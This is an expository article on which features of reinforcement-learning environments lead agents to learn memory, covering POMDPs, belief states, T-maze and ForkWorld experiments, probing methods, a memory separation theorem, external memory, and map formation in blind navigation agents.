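# Which features of training environments lead reinforcement-learning agents to learn memory and long-horizon planning

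## Memory, belief and horizon in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that it collects more of them. The environment can be a board game, a simulated robot arm or a set of programming jobs. Some trained agents carry information forward in time, estimate what they cannot see, and plan by representing possible future actions and comparing their results before choosing. Others with the same architecture learn fixed reactions to what they currently observe. Part of the difference comes from the training environment, including how much of it is hidden from the agent, how many tasks it contains, how much chance and threats shape it, and how long the agent must wait for rewards.

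### One maze, one cue

A toy problem called the T-maze can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used it to test agents with memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. The cue is visible only from the starting cell. The rest of the corridor looks the same until the agent reaches a junction and has to turn.

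At each time step the agent receives an observation (the cue, a piece of corridor or the junction), takes an action (a move in one of four directions) and collects a reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Lambrechts, studies a version in which the reward is 4 for reaching the treasure, −0.1 for bumping into a wall and 0 otherwise. Turning at the junction ends the episode, whether or not the agent chose correctly, and the environment resets with the treasure's location drawn again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

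The world state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's position and the treasure's location, which gives 102 combinations before the final turn in a corridor of 50 steps. A Markov decision process describes such a problem using a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next world state, a reward rule, a starting distribution and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current world state and action. If an agent sees the whole world state, a reactive policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone, can therefore do as well as any policy that uses memory.

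A partially observable Markov decision process has all of these parts, but the agent cannot see the world state. Instead it receives an observation o from a set of possible observations, with probability O(o | s) when the world state is s. Partial observability makes memory necessary only in some cases, which theorems identify. The T-maze is a clear one. The junction looks the same whether the treasure is up or down, so an agent with a reactive policy can only guess.

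The return an agent loses by guessing depends on the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards. Lambrechts set γ to 0.98, so with a 50-step corridor the best possible return is 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 1.46. An agent that guesses at the junction gets half of that on average, 0.73. With a 100-step corridor, the figures fall to 0.53 and 0.27. With γ at 0.9 and a 50-step corridor, the best possible return is only 0.02, and remembering the cue adds about 0.01 to the agent's average return. The horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards still count, thus determines how much return the agent loses by forgetting the cue. This is separate from how far back an agent must trace the credit for a reward. In the longer maze, the cue is 100 steps old when the agent needs it, but the reward comes immediately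 after the turn that the cue determines.

### Chance and missing information

Random events and hidden facts both make an agent's future uncertain, but they put different demands on memory. Lambrechts also ran a version of the 50-step maze in which, at any step, the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3. This lowers the best expected return from 1.46 to 0.28. Remembering more would not recover any of that loss, because nothing in the past predicts the next random move. If the cue stayed in view all the way to the junction, a reactive policy would still be as good as any other, even with the random moves.

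Randomness can, however, add to what the observations already leave out. An agent in a featureless corridor could work out its position by counting steps if its moves were reliable. Random slips make the count wrong, so the agent's position becomes a second hidden fact alongside the treasure's position. The extra uncertainty does no harm in this maze because the best move is the same in every corridor cell, but it would matter in a maze with side doors.

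### The belief state

The ideal way to handle hidden facts is to keep a probability for every possible world state, given everything observed and done so far. This is the belief state, b. After an action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

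The sum over T updates the old probabilities to account for the action. The factor O then weights each world state by how likely the agent's latest observation would be in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the cue in the T-maze is faulty and shows the correct direction only 80 per cent of the time, and the agent looks at it twice, with independent errors. Before looking, "up" and "down" each have probability 0.5. The first look shows "up":

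0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The treasure does not move between looks, so 0.8 is the starting point for the next update. If the second look also shows "up", the result is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

If it shows "down" instead, the two looks cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The agent then sets off along the corridor, where the cells look the same under both layouts, so the factor O cancels out of every later update and the belief about the treasure doesn't change before the junction. The agent has to remember that belief until then, because no later observation will supply it again.

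The second look does not improve the agent's accuracy. When it agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and when it disagrees, the agent can only guess, so on average it still turns correctly 80 per cent of the time. With a third look, an agent that kept the full belief can follow the majority and is right in nearly 90 per cent of episodes, while an agent that stored only the first cue stays at 80 per cent. The result of the second look is therefore worth storing only if another look will follow.

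An agent that knows the belief state needs no other information about its past to act optimally, a result Lambrechts traces to Karl Åström's work in 1965. But computing the belief state requires exact knowledge of T and O, which a learning agent lacks, and a sum over all world states, which is infeasible when there are very many. So in practice, agents have to learn a substitute.

### Where an agent can keep its past

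One substitute is a recurrent neural network. It carries a list of numbers, its internal state z, from each step to the next, and updates the list with each new action and observation:

$$z_t = u_\theta(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts. The belief update has the same form, computing a new summary from the old one and the latest action and observation. But the network doesn't have to compute probabilities, and its internal state may hold less information than the belief or a good deal that the belief leaves out.

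A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives a window of earlier steps, called its context, and looks back at them directly each time it acts. It doesn't need to compress the steps inside this window, but it loses everything earlier unless the designers add another store. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer with a recurrent network on T-mazes, training both on recorded runs. The transformer succeeded only in corridors no longer than those it had trained on. The recurrent network kept working in longer ones but was harder to train. At a training length of 300, its success rate was 0.87 against the transformer's 1.00, and at 600 and 900 it collapsed.

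An agent can also use memory to learn. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains on many tasks and learns to adapt to a new one within an episode while its weights stay fixed. For example, a T-maze might use a coloured light as a cue, with the meaning of red and green changing from one episode to the next and twenty trips to the junction in each episode. No fixed rule works, so the agent has to try a turn, remember what happened and use the result on later trips. The agent's lifetime is the number of steps it has to learn and exploit one task. Formally, this is partial observability again, with the identity of the task as the hidden part of the world state.

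### Does memory pay?

Three questions about memory are easily confused, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The first is whether memory would help an agent get more reward, which depends on the environment and its rewards. The second is whether training produces a useful memory, which also depends on the network and the learning algorithm. The third is whether a particular trained network uses what it has stored.

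In the T-maze, the benefit of memory can be calculated directly, since the expected return is 1.46 with memory and 0.73 without. In richer environments, researchers train agents and compare their performance. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call an environment "memory improvable" if an agent with more information about the world state outperforms an agent with less, other things being roughly equal. In their example, the game Battleship, a memoryless agent that observes only whether its last shot hit gives the lower limit. An agent that also observes a chart of all its past shots shows what perfect memory would achieve. An agent that sees the ships gives an upper limit, but memory alone often can't reach it.

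It is hard to compare recurrent and memoryless agents with other things equal. On several simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only part of the world state beat memoryless agents that saw all of it. Missing information cannot be an advantage, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, for instance by being easier to train. The width of the network and the number of environment copies running in parallel also affected the results. A recurrent agent's win over a memoryless one is therefore weak evidence that a task requires memory, unless the comparison also includes a better-informed agent.

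### Does training find it?

Training can fail to produce a useful memory even when that memory is very small. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, calculated the least information that a network must carry to reproduce an expert's behaviour. For a T-maze with a two-way cue, this is one bit at any corridor length. They then trained networks to copy an expert's recorded moves, which removes exploration and delayed reward from the problem. Recurrent networks with 128 numbers in their internal state solved the maze in all eight runs at lengths up to 50 and in seven of eight at length 100. Networks with four or eight numbers failed in every run at lengths 20, 50 and 100, although one number can easily store one bit. The small networks also had smaller layers elsewhere, so the size of the internal state may not be the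 whole cause. Another test used a two-bit cue and a different design whose memory could take 16 values. These networks succeeded in six of eight runs at length 5, one at length 20 and none at length 40.

The simplest sign that an agent has learned to use memory is a score that no reactive policy could reach. To test for long-term memory, every delay must be longer than the agent's context. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a transformer agent with a context of 14 steps on a task that required it to recall a cue. When the delay varied between 7 and 22 steps, the agent scored well and seemed to have long-term memory, but it failed when the delay was fixed at 22.

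Agents can also store information in the environment instead of in memory. In a T-maze, an agent could hug the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other, then use its position to tell which cue it saw. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper on memory architectures, uses a maze that prevents the agent from recording the cue this way during the delay. Li and colleagues found a subtler case with a simulated robot arm that weighed an object, put it down, waited, and then had to grasp it from a side that depended on its weight. In the first recordings, the weight class could be predicted from observations during the wait with an accuracy of 0.885, where chance is 0.25, because the loaded arm had been setting objects down a few millimetres out of place. Once a fixture reset the object's position, accuracy fell to chance.

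Researchers use probes to study an agent's internal state. A probe is a simple model trained to read a given quantity, such as the cue, from that state, usually without changing the agent. If it succeeds on episodes it was not trained on, the information is there, but the agent's training did not necessarily put it there. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, an August 2026 study, includes a recurrent network with random weights as a control. On one cue-recall task, a probe read the cue from this untrained network with an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00, because inputs leave traces in a recurrent network even without training. The choice of probe also matters. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports that a linear probe was too weak to recover the layout of a maze, and that a much stronger one raises the worry that it could extract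 almost anything about the past.

### Does the agent use it?

Even a probe that recovers information perfectly from a trained network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the total of all three. The output depends only on the third. A probe can recover i + j and k from the first two units without error, but deleting either of those units would not change the output.

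Larger networks can also hold information they do not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Lambrechts added four random quantities to the T-maze that did not affect the reward. Training reduced the information about them in the internal state, but at the end of training the state still held more about these four quantities than about the facts that mattered. One robot policy from Li and colleagues held its arm in positions 5.7 centimetres apart depending on the cue, but then chose the slot for its object no better than chance.

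An agent's behaviour gives more direct evidence of memory. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, measure how much an agent's past reveals about its next action once the current observation is known. A policy that scores zero at every step is reactive, while a score above zero at any step means the agent must have some memory, whatever its internal design. They applied the measure to agents that were trained on 49 Atari games and received the last four screen frames, and found that use of the older frames differed sharply between games. The measure misses memory that an agent is holding but not yet using. In the T-maze, it gives one bit at the junction, but zero in the corridor, because a successful agent moves right whatever the cue was, even though it remembers the cue the whole way.

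In the most convincing test, the experimenter stops the agent at the junction, keeps the observation the same, and replaces the agent's internal state with one from an episode with the opposite cue. If the agent now turns the other way, it was using the stored cue. Other changes in behaviour are not enough to show this. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes such swaps on robot policies, with each robot's own history put back as a control for the disturbance caused by swapping. A history from an episode with the opposite target could change a robot's path but leave it on the same branch of the task.

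The same method can be applied to language-model agents that save notes in files and reread them after their context has been replaced. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports an experiment that copied runs at that point and continued the copies with intact notes, blank notes or notes from a different task of the same kind. Compared with intact notes, blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. Success fell in all four environments, so the trained agents were using the content of their notes.

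## When an agent needs memory and when it can do without

Memory helps in the T-maze because the correct turn depends on where the treasure is, but the junction always looks the same. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their theorem covers any environment with such a junction and any form of memory, and it gives a numerical performance threshold above which an agent must have memory.

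### The memory separation theorem

Each episode takes place in one of several hidden versions of the environment, called domains, and the domain stays fixed until the episode ends. The domain can affect what the agent's actions do. The agent sees a goal, such as a place to reach, and everything about the world state except the domain, which it has to work out from what happens when it acts. Its memory, M, is whatever it keeps of its history, and its choice of action depends only on M and the goal. M can be the internal state of a recurrent network, a transformer's context or anything else computed from the history.

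The theorem assumes two domains that share a bottleneck, which is an observed state that any sufficiently good policy reaches in both domains by step T with probability at least ρ. For some goal, each domain must have a set of good actions at the bottleneck, and the two sets must have no action in common. Every good action must also be worth at least Δ, the value gap, more than every other action, counting all discounted reward from the bottleneck onward and assuming optimal play afterwards.

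Let δ be the agent's shortfall, the most return it loses in any domain and for any goal compared with the best policy for that domain. Yamin and colleagues prove that the agent's memory at the bottleneck must differ between the two domains if

$$\delta < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma^{T}\,\Delta$$

Suppose the agent's memory at the bottleneck were distributed identically in both domains. The agent would then act identically in both. No action is good in both, so its probabilities of acting well in the two domains add up to at most 1, and in at least one domain it acts badly at least half the time. Each bad action lowers the return from that point on by at least Δ. Measured from the start of the episode, this loss is multiplied by γ^T for the delay and by ρ for the probability of reaching the bottleneck. The agent therefore loses at least half of ργ^TΔ in that domain, which contradicts the assumption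 about its shortfall.

The threshold is therefore the expected return an agent loses by guessing between two options at the bottleneck. In the 50-step T-maze, that loss is ½ × 0.98⁵⁰ × 4, or about 0.73.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on how different the memories must be. The measure is total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the agent reaches the bottleneck at step t₁ in one domain and t₂ in the other, then

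$$\mathrm{TV} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\delta}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1}\Delta} - \frac{\delta}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2}\Delta}$$

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative.

If the agent always reaches the bottleneck (ρ = 1), the discount factor is 0.99 and the value gap is 0.5, a bottleneck at step 20 gives a threshold of about 0.20. An agent with a shortfall of 0.01 is far below that, so the bound puts the distance between its memories at 0.95 or more, and an ideal probe could identify the domain correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. If the bottleneck comes at step 500, the threshold drops to about 0.002. The same agent is now above it, and the bound is zero. The agent might have no memory of the domain, because tossing a coin at step 500 reduces the discounted return from the start very little.

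A good overall score is therefore poor evidence that an agent remembers what it needs for late decisions. It is also poor evidence for rare decisions, since a bottleneck that comes up in one episode out of ten has a tenth of the threshold of one that comes up in every episode. T counts the steps from the start of the episode to the decision, regardless of the information's age, so the threshold at step 500 is just as low for a clue from step 499 as for a clue from step 1. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 brings the threshold at step 500 back up to 0.15.

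The classical result is that the belief state is sufficient for acting optimally, whereas the claim here is that a good enough agent must have some memory that distinguishes the domains, whether or not it computes probabilities. The agent must also use that memory, because the observation and the goal are the same in both domains and only the memory can make the actions differ.

The premise is demanding, because the agent must be nearly optimal in every domain and for every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a related result that needs only good average performance. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a probability of at least 0.75 after one and at most 0.25 after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories places the same bet on both, so it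 is wrong about one of them. The wrong bet succeeds at most a third as often as the right one, so averaged over the two histories the agent loses at least a third of what it could have achieved. If it merges histories in this way in a tenth of its tests, its average loss is at least 0.033. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep histories apart if the tests contain no bet that separates them.

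### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues built a small grid called ForkWorld to illustrate their theorem. A four-cell corridor ends at a fork, with one three-cell arm leading up and another leading down. In half the episodes, the environment swaps the effects of the "up" and "down" actions. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach, but not whether the actions are swapped. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and nothing for the wrong one, and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

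The corridor holds no clue, because "left" and "right" always work normally. The agent has to try an arm, see which way it moves and turn back if it went wrong. Back at the fork, it gets the same observation as before, so it needs to remember what just happened.

The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight random seeds per kind. They then fitted a linear probe to read the domain from the agents' internal activity at the fork.

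| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first arrival | Probe accuracy, later arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Window of three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, observations only | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, observations and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Memoryless, told the domain | 1.00 | | |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | | |

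On first arrival, the probe identifies the domain no better than chance for any agent, because nothing has revealed it yet. After a visit to an arm, the probe identifies the domain almost perfectly for every agent with memory, but still no better than chance for the memoryless one.

The success rates are harder to interpret. Picking an arm at random and sticking to it would succeed half the time, but the memoryless agent reached only 0.19, a gap that lack of information cannot explain. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals: the same action at the same observation turned out well in one domain and badly in the other, so the agent never settled on an arm and often dithered at the fork or retreated into the corridor until time ran out. The recurrent agents also fell short for some reason other than missing information, since one that was told the domain, and so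 had nothing to remember, still reached only 0.78. The window's lead over the recurrent agents could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 0.1.

ForkWorld is not a strict test of the theorem, either. The theorem measures an agent's shortfall against the best policy for a known domain, so time spent identifying the domain counts as a loss. Even a perfect explorer would have to make a wrong turn now and then. No agent's memory can differ between domains on first arrival, so the theorem itself implies that no agent in ForkWorld can bring its shortfall below the threshold there. The experiment does show the more ordinary point that an agent needs memory to use the result of a test it has just carried out.

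### When one action suits every situation

An agent doesn't need memory to tell hidden states apart if the same action is good in all of them. This is true along the corridor of a T-maze, so the agent needs memory only at the junction at the end.

Whether such an action exists depends on the goals. For example, a driver may be unable to see whether there is ice under the snow. If the only goal is to arrive safely, driving slowly works with or without ice, and the driver can forget whether the car skidded at the last bend. If the driver sometimes has to arrive within ten minutes, driving slowly is no longer good enough when there is no ice, so it is worth remembering whether the car skidded. Adding goals can create a need for memory but cannot remove one, since the agent still has to meet the old goals.

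The theorem compares domains two at a time, so it misses some cases where an agent needs memory. Suppose the good actions at a bottleneck are a and b in one domain, b and c in another, and a and c in a third. Any two of these domains share a good action, so the theorem doesn't apply to any pair. But no single action is good in all three, so an agent that does well in all of them still needs to remember something about which domain it is in.

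### When the last few observations are enough

A robot with a camera can work out its position from one image, but it needs two or three in a row to work out its speed. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies problems of this type, in which the last m observations and the actions between them always determine the world state. It proves that some policy using only those m steps does as well as any policy using the whole history.

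Such an agent still has memory, but its designers supply it by giving the agent its recent observations along with the current one, a technique called frame stacking. The agent then only has to learn how to use them. In ForkWorld, a window of three observations is just long enough to cover the fork, the step into an arm and the step back.

The experience an agent needs grows quickly with the length of the window. Efroni and colleagues show that, with A possible actions, the hardest problems of this kind require experience at least proportional to A^m. For four actions, that factor is 64 when m is 3, about a million when m is 10, and about 10³⁰ when m is 50. Their algorithm needs experience that grows with A^m, the number of world states and the length of the episode, but not with the number of possible observations, which is practically unlimited for camera images. For partially observable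 problems in general, the experience needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the whole episode, so problems with a small m need far less.

Sliding windows are inefficient in the T-maze. According to *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), a corridor of length L requires a window of L + 2 observations, nearly all of which show the same featureless corridor. The paper proposes letting the agent learn which observation to discard when its window is full, instead of always dropping the oldest. An agent that learned to keep the cue could then solve a long maze with a small window. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) replaces the window with running averages of past observations, in which older observations gradually fade. Agents using these averages handled considerably longer T-mazes than agents using frame stacking.

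### Memory kept in the environment

An agent can avoid having to remember something by leaving a mark in its environment, as people do when they put a book by the door so they won't forget it. The theorem then no longer applies, because the mark makes the two situations look different at the bottleneck, and a reactive policy can respond to that difference.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, tested this with a cart that has to drive to a loading point, pick up a load and bring it back to an unloading point. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look the same in both directions. They added one external bit to the agent's observations and two actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. A reactive policy can then solve the problem by setting the bit at the unloading point, driving right while it is set, clearing it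 at the loading point and driving left while it is clear.

One experiment trained agents with two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, for 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. On a track with five locations, most runs of both algorithms settled on the optimal trip of nine steps, although a few found it and then lost it again. When a second loading point that led to a punishment was added, VAPS still came close to the best policy in every run, but SARSA did not. If an agent with a good policy picked up the wrong load while exploring, SARSA assigned equal blame to every choice along the way, while VAPS assigned more to the unusual choice. An agent with an external memory bit doesn't have to carry information internally, but it still has to learn when to write the bit and what to do after reading it, which depends on assigning credit correctly.

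It is debatable how much the environment contributes to this effect, since a bit that only the agent can set and always sees is much like one more number in its internal state. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect without a purpose-built memory. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that a particular other observation came earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that someone had the page open. They prove that a history containing an artifact can always be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

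In one set of experiments, agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. A simple linear agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was visible than one with 64 weights did when no path was visible. Without a path, linear agents with fewer than 256 weights never reached the goal. Even a randomly drawn path or a set of landmarks helped in some cases.

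These results are about memory only in a loose sense. Martin and colleagues measure memory by the number of weights an agent learns, not by what it carries forward within an episode. Every cell has its own faint noise pattern, so a large enough network could find its way just by reacting to what it sees. The researchers drew the fixed paths themselves, so the paths are more like signposts than records of the agent's past.

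In another of their experiments, which comes closer to memory in the usual sense, the agent left a slowly fading trail and received no reward for making or following it. Total reward rose at nearly every network size, but the evidence that the trail had substituted for extra weights was statistically significant at only one size. Agents can evidently benefit from traces they leave by accident. The objects that Li and colleagues' robot arm misplaced were also traces of this sort.

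Groups of agents can share such marks. Biologists call this stigmergy, and the standard example is ants laying scent trails to food. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) gives simulated robots, each of which sees only its immediate surroundings, a shared map of "digital pheromone". At every step, the level at each spot falls by a fixed fraction, and robot activity there raises it. With a decay rate of 0.1, a spot that no robot visits keeps about 35 per cent of its level after ten steps. The decay rate sets how far back this memory reaches, whatever networks the robots have. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) models worms that leave chemical marks at patches of food. It proves that the swarm's choices change in the same way as under a known learning rule, even though no worm needs to remember how earlier choices turned out.

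Agents built on language models can store information in many places outside their own networks, so looking for memory only inside the network would miss it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, comments and task queues, where one agent's work prompts the next agent's without direct messages.

### Choosing at random

An agent with no memory, no window of recent observations and no marks left in its environment can still choose actions at random. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much this can help in a problem with two actions, A and B, and two states that look the same to the agent. In the first state, A earns a reward of R and leads to the second state, while B earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state, B earns R and leads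 to the first state, while A earns −R and leaves the state unchanged.

An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing by coin toss earns 0 on average. Alternating between A and B loses R at most once, on the first step, and then earns R at every step, but the agent has to remember its last action. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed choice returns −8, the coin toss 0 and alternation at least 8, while an agent that could see the state would get 10. Because R can be arbitrarily large, so can the gap between the coin toss and the best fixed choice, and the gap between the coin toss and the best policy for an agent that sees the state.

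In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh trained agents to find such policies. On the two-state problem, their agent learned to choose A and B about equally often. In a grid world with 11 cells and six distinct observations, the randomised policy earned a reward of 0.047 per step, against 0.024 for the best fixed reactive policy. An agent with memory had earned 0.12 in the same world, so randomising closed about a quarter of the gap. Randomising worked better when the task was to assign jobs to three servers. The agent saw the type of each new job but not the queues. It placed 87 per cent of jobs when it always chose the server best suited to the type, and 95 per cent when it sent some jobs elsewhere at random, because this kept any one queue from filling up.

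Random choice works when mistakes do little harm and the agent can try again. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a hallway whose cells all look alike, where the best reactive policy walks east with probability of about 0.6 and west with probability of about 0.4. The agent wastes steps but can always turn round. In the T-maze, a wrong turn ends the episode, and an agent that picks a direction at random does no better on average than one that always goes up. In the theorem's terms, a chance to correct mistakes reduces the value gap Δ, which lowers the threshold and allows more agents to do without memory.

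A policy with a little memory can outperform even a good randomised policy without it. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example in which the best deterministic reactive policy reaches its target with probability ⅔. Randomising raises the probability but always leaves it below 1. A policy that remembers the previous observation, and whether it has seen a certain observation an odd or even number of times, succeeds every time. Finding the best reactive policy is also NP-hard, with or without randomness, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

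### Good agents and trained agents

The theorem of Yamin and colleagues applies to agents that already perform well. If an agent's shortfall is below the threshold, it has the memory. The theorem does not show whether training will produce such an agent. Training can fail to do so even on a small task, as when several of the recurrent networks in ForkWorld failed at one with ten cells.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, measured how much partial observability harms learning separately from how much it limits the policy class, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent tries to hold a quantity near zero while a second quantity, which it never observes, keeps pushing the first one around. Memory would let the agent estimate the hidden push from recent movements, but it would help only a little, because the best reactive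 policy's control cost is just 10.4 per cent higher than that of the best possible controller.

A standard learning algorithm fails to find even that reactive policy. The algorithm uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future costs. The critic receives only the first quantity and wrongly attributes the effects of the hidden push to it. At the best reactive policy, it estimates how steeply costs curve upward away from zero at 16.7, when the true figure is 1.11. The actor then learns to correct every deviation far too strongly. Gözel calculates that the algorithm settles on a policy with costs 35 per cent higher than those of the best reactive one.

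Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem for ten million steps, with five seeds per setting. Some saw only the current observation, while others saw a window of the last 32, which contain enough information to estimate the hidden push. The best reactive policy has a cost of 0.220. With one common setting of the learning algorithm, the median cost was 0.318 without the window and 0.317 with it. Costs fell much further, to 0.234 without the window and 0.227 with it, when the algorithm added up real costs over more steps before relying on the critic for the rest. An earlier version of the code had shown some benefit from the window, but this disappeared in longer runs with a standard implementation. No network in any run did better than the best reactive policy, although those with the window had the information to do so, and Gözel concludes that networks don't necessarily use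 the memory they are given.

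## What agents learn to store when part of the world is hidden

Memory offered an advantage of only about 10 per cent in Gözel's problem, and the networks showed no sign of using it. When the advantage is much larger, agents often learn to use memory, and researchers can examine what they store.

### Finding the way without seeing

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps. It observed its own position and heading and the coordinates of the goal, all relative to its starting point. It had no camera or sense of touch, so the walls and furniture were hidden from it. The network was an LSTM, a common recurrent design, with no built-in map. The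 agent earned reward for shortening the walkable distance to the goal and for stopping there.

After training in 483 houses, the blind agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in 18 new houses. An agent with a depth camera, trained by other researchers on more houses, reached it in 94.0 per cent. The blind agents took longer routes, scoring 62.9 for path efficiency against the sighted agent's 83.0. On this scale, always taking the shortest path scores 100 and a failed episode scores 0. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46, even when an oracle supplied the better direction, left or right.

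The agents also learned to follow walls, which requires them to detect collisions. They cannot sense collisions directly, but they can infer one when a forward move changes their position less than usual. A linear probe detected collisions from the agents' internal state with 98 per cent accuracy, and a probe using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers reached 96 per cent.

Noticing a collision takes only a step or two of memory. Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the useful memory went by rebuilding the agents' internal state at every step from only the last k observations. The agents almost never reached the goal with k = 1, and performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, or 89 metres of walking. This figure is rough because cutting off the past puts a trained network in a situation that didn't occur in training. But agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps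 also performed worse than agents with no limit.

The theorem of Yamin and colleagues would not have required such a long memory, because the discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004 of its value. The agent still learned one because its learning algorithm, like most in common use, does not give late decisions less weight than early ones. The agent also earned reward for progress at every step, so using an old memory brought reward immediately.

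### Moving a memory into another agent

Wijmans and colleagues then copied one agent's memory into another. The first agent walked from a start S to a target T. The second agent, which had the same design, started at S with the first agent's final internal state and also had to reach T. The researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, but this training did not change the first agent. They ran all tests in houses that were new to both agents.

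The second agent scored 85.0 for path efficiency, against 62.9 for the first. This difference somewhat overstates the benefit of the transplanted memory, because the test left out the 5 per cent of episodes in which the first agent had failed. Two control groups give a fairer baseline. One received an empty memory, and the other received the internal state of an untrained network that had been along the same path. Agents given the first agent's memory scored 13 points higher than both. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, so useful storage depended on training here, unlike in the cue-recall task, where a probe could read the cue from a network with random weights.

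The transplanted memory helped just as much when the second agent had to walk from T back to S, which a map would explain better than a list of the first agent's moves. The second agent also skipped the first agent's detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62 per cent of the first agents' paths contained at least one loop, with an average length of about 100 steps. The second agent's shortcuts through unvisited space were more modest. On the less efficient routes, it was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the way back, which suggests that it cut corners more than it crossed unexplored rooms.

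A separate decoder network could draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path from the agent's internal state. The plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5 per cent on average, against 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory. Some of the detail came from what the decoder had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

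The agents' memory was selective. A decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when given memory from a different episode. It was less reliable for places the agent had visited on a detour. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the maps depend on the goal, since the agents forget what does not help them reach it. They base this on the forgotten detours rather than on comparing maps made for different goals in the same house.

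Two further experiments connect the maps to hidden information. An agent trained in just one house with fixed coordinates needed to know only its position. It learned near-perfect shortest paths, did not follow walls, and failed in every episode in a new house. Results were mixed for agents with a depth camera, perhaps because an agent that can see the room has little reason to remember its shape. The trained network's memory scored lower than an untrained network's on one measure of map accuracy (40.1 against 42.9 per cent) and higher on another (61.8 against 53.1).

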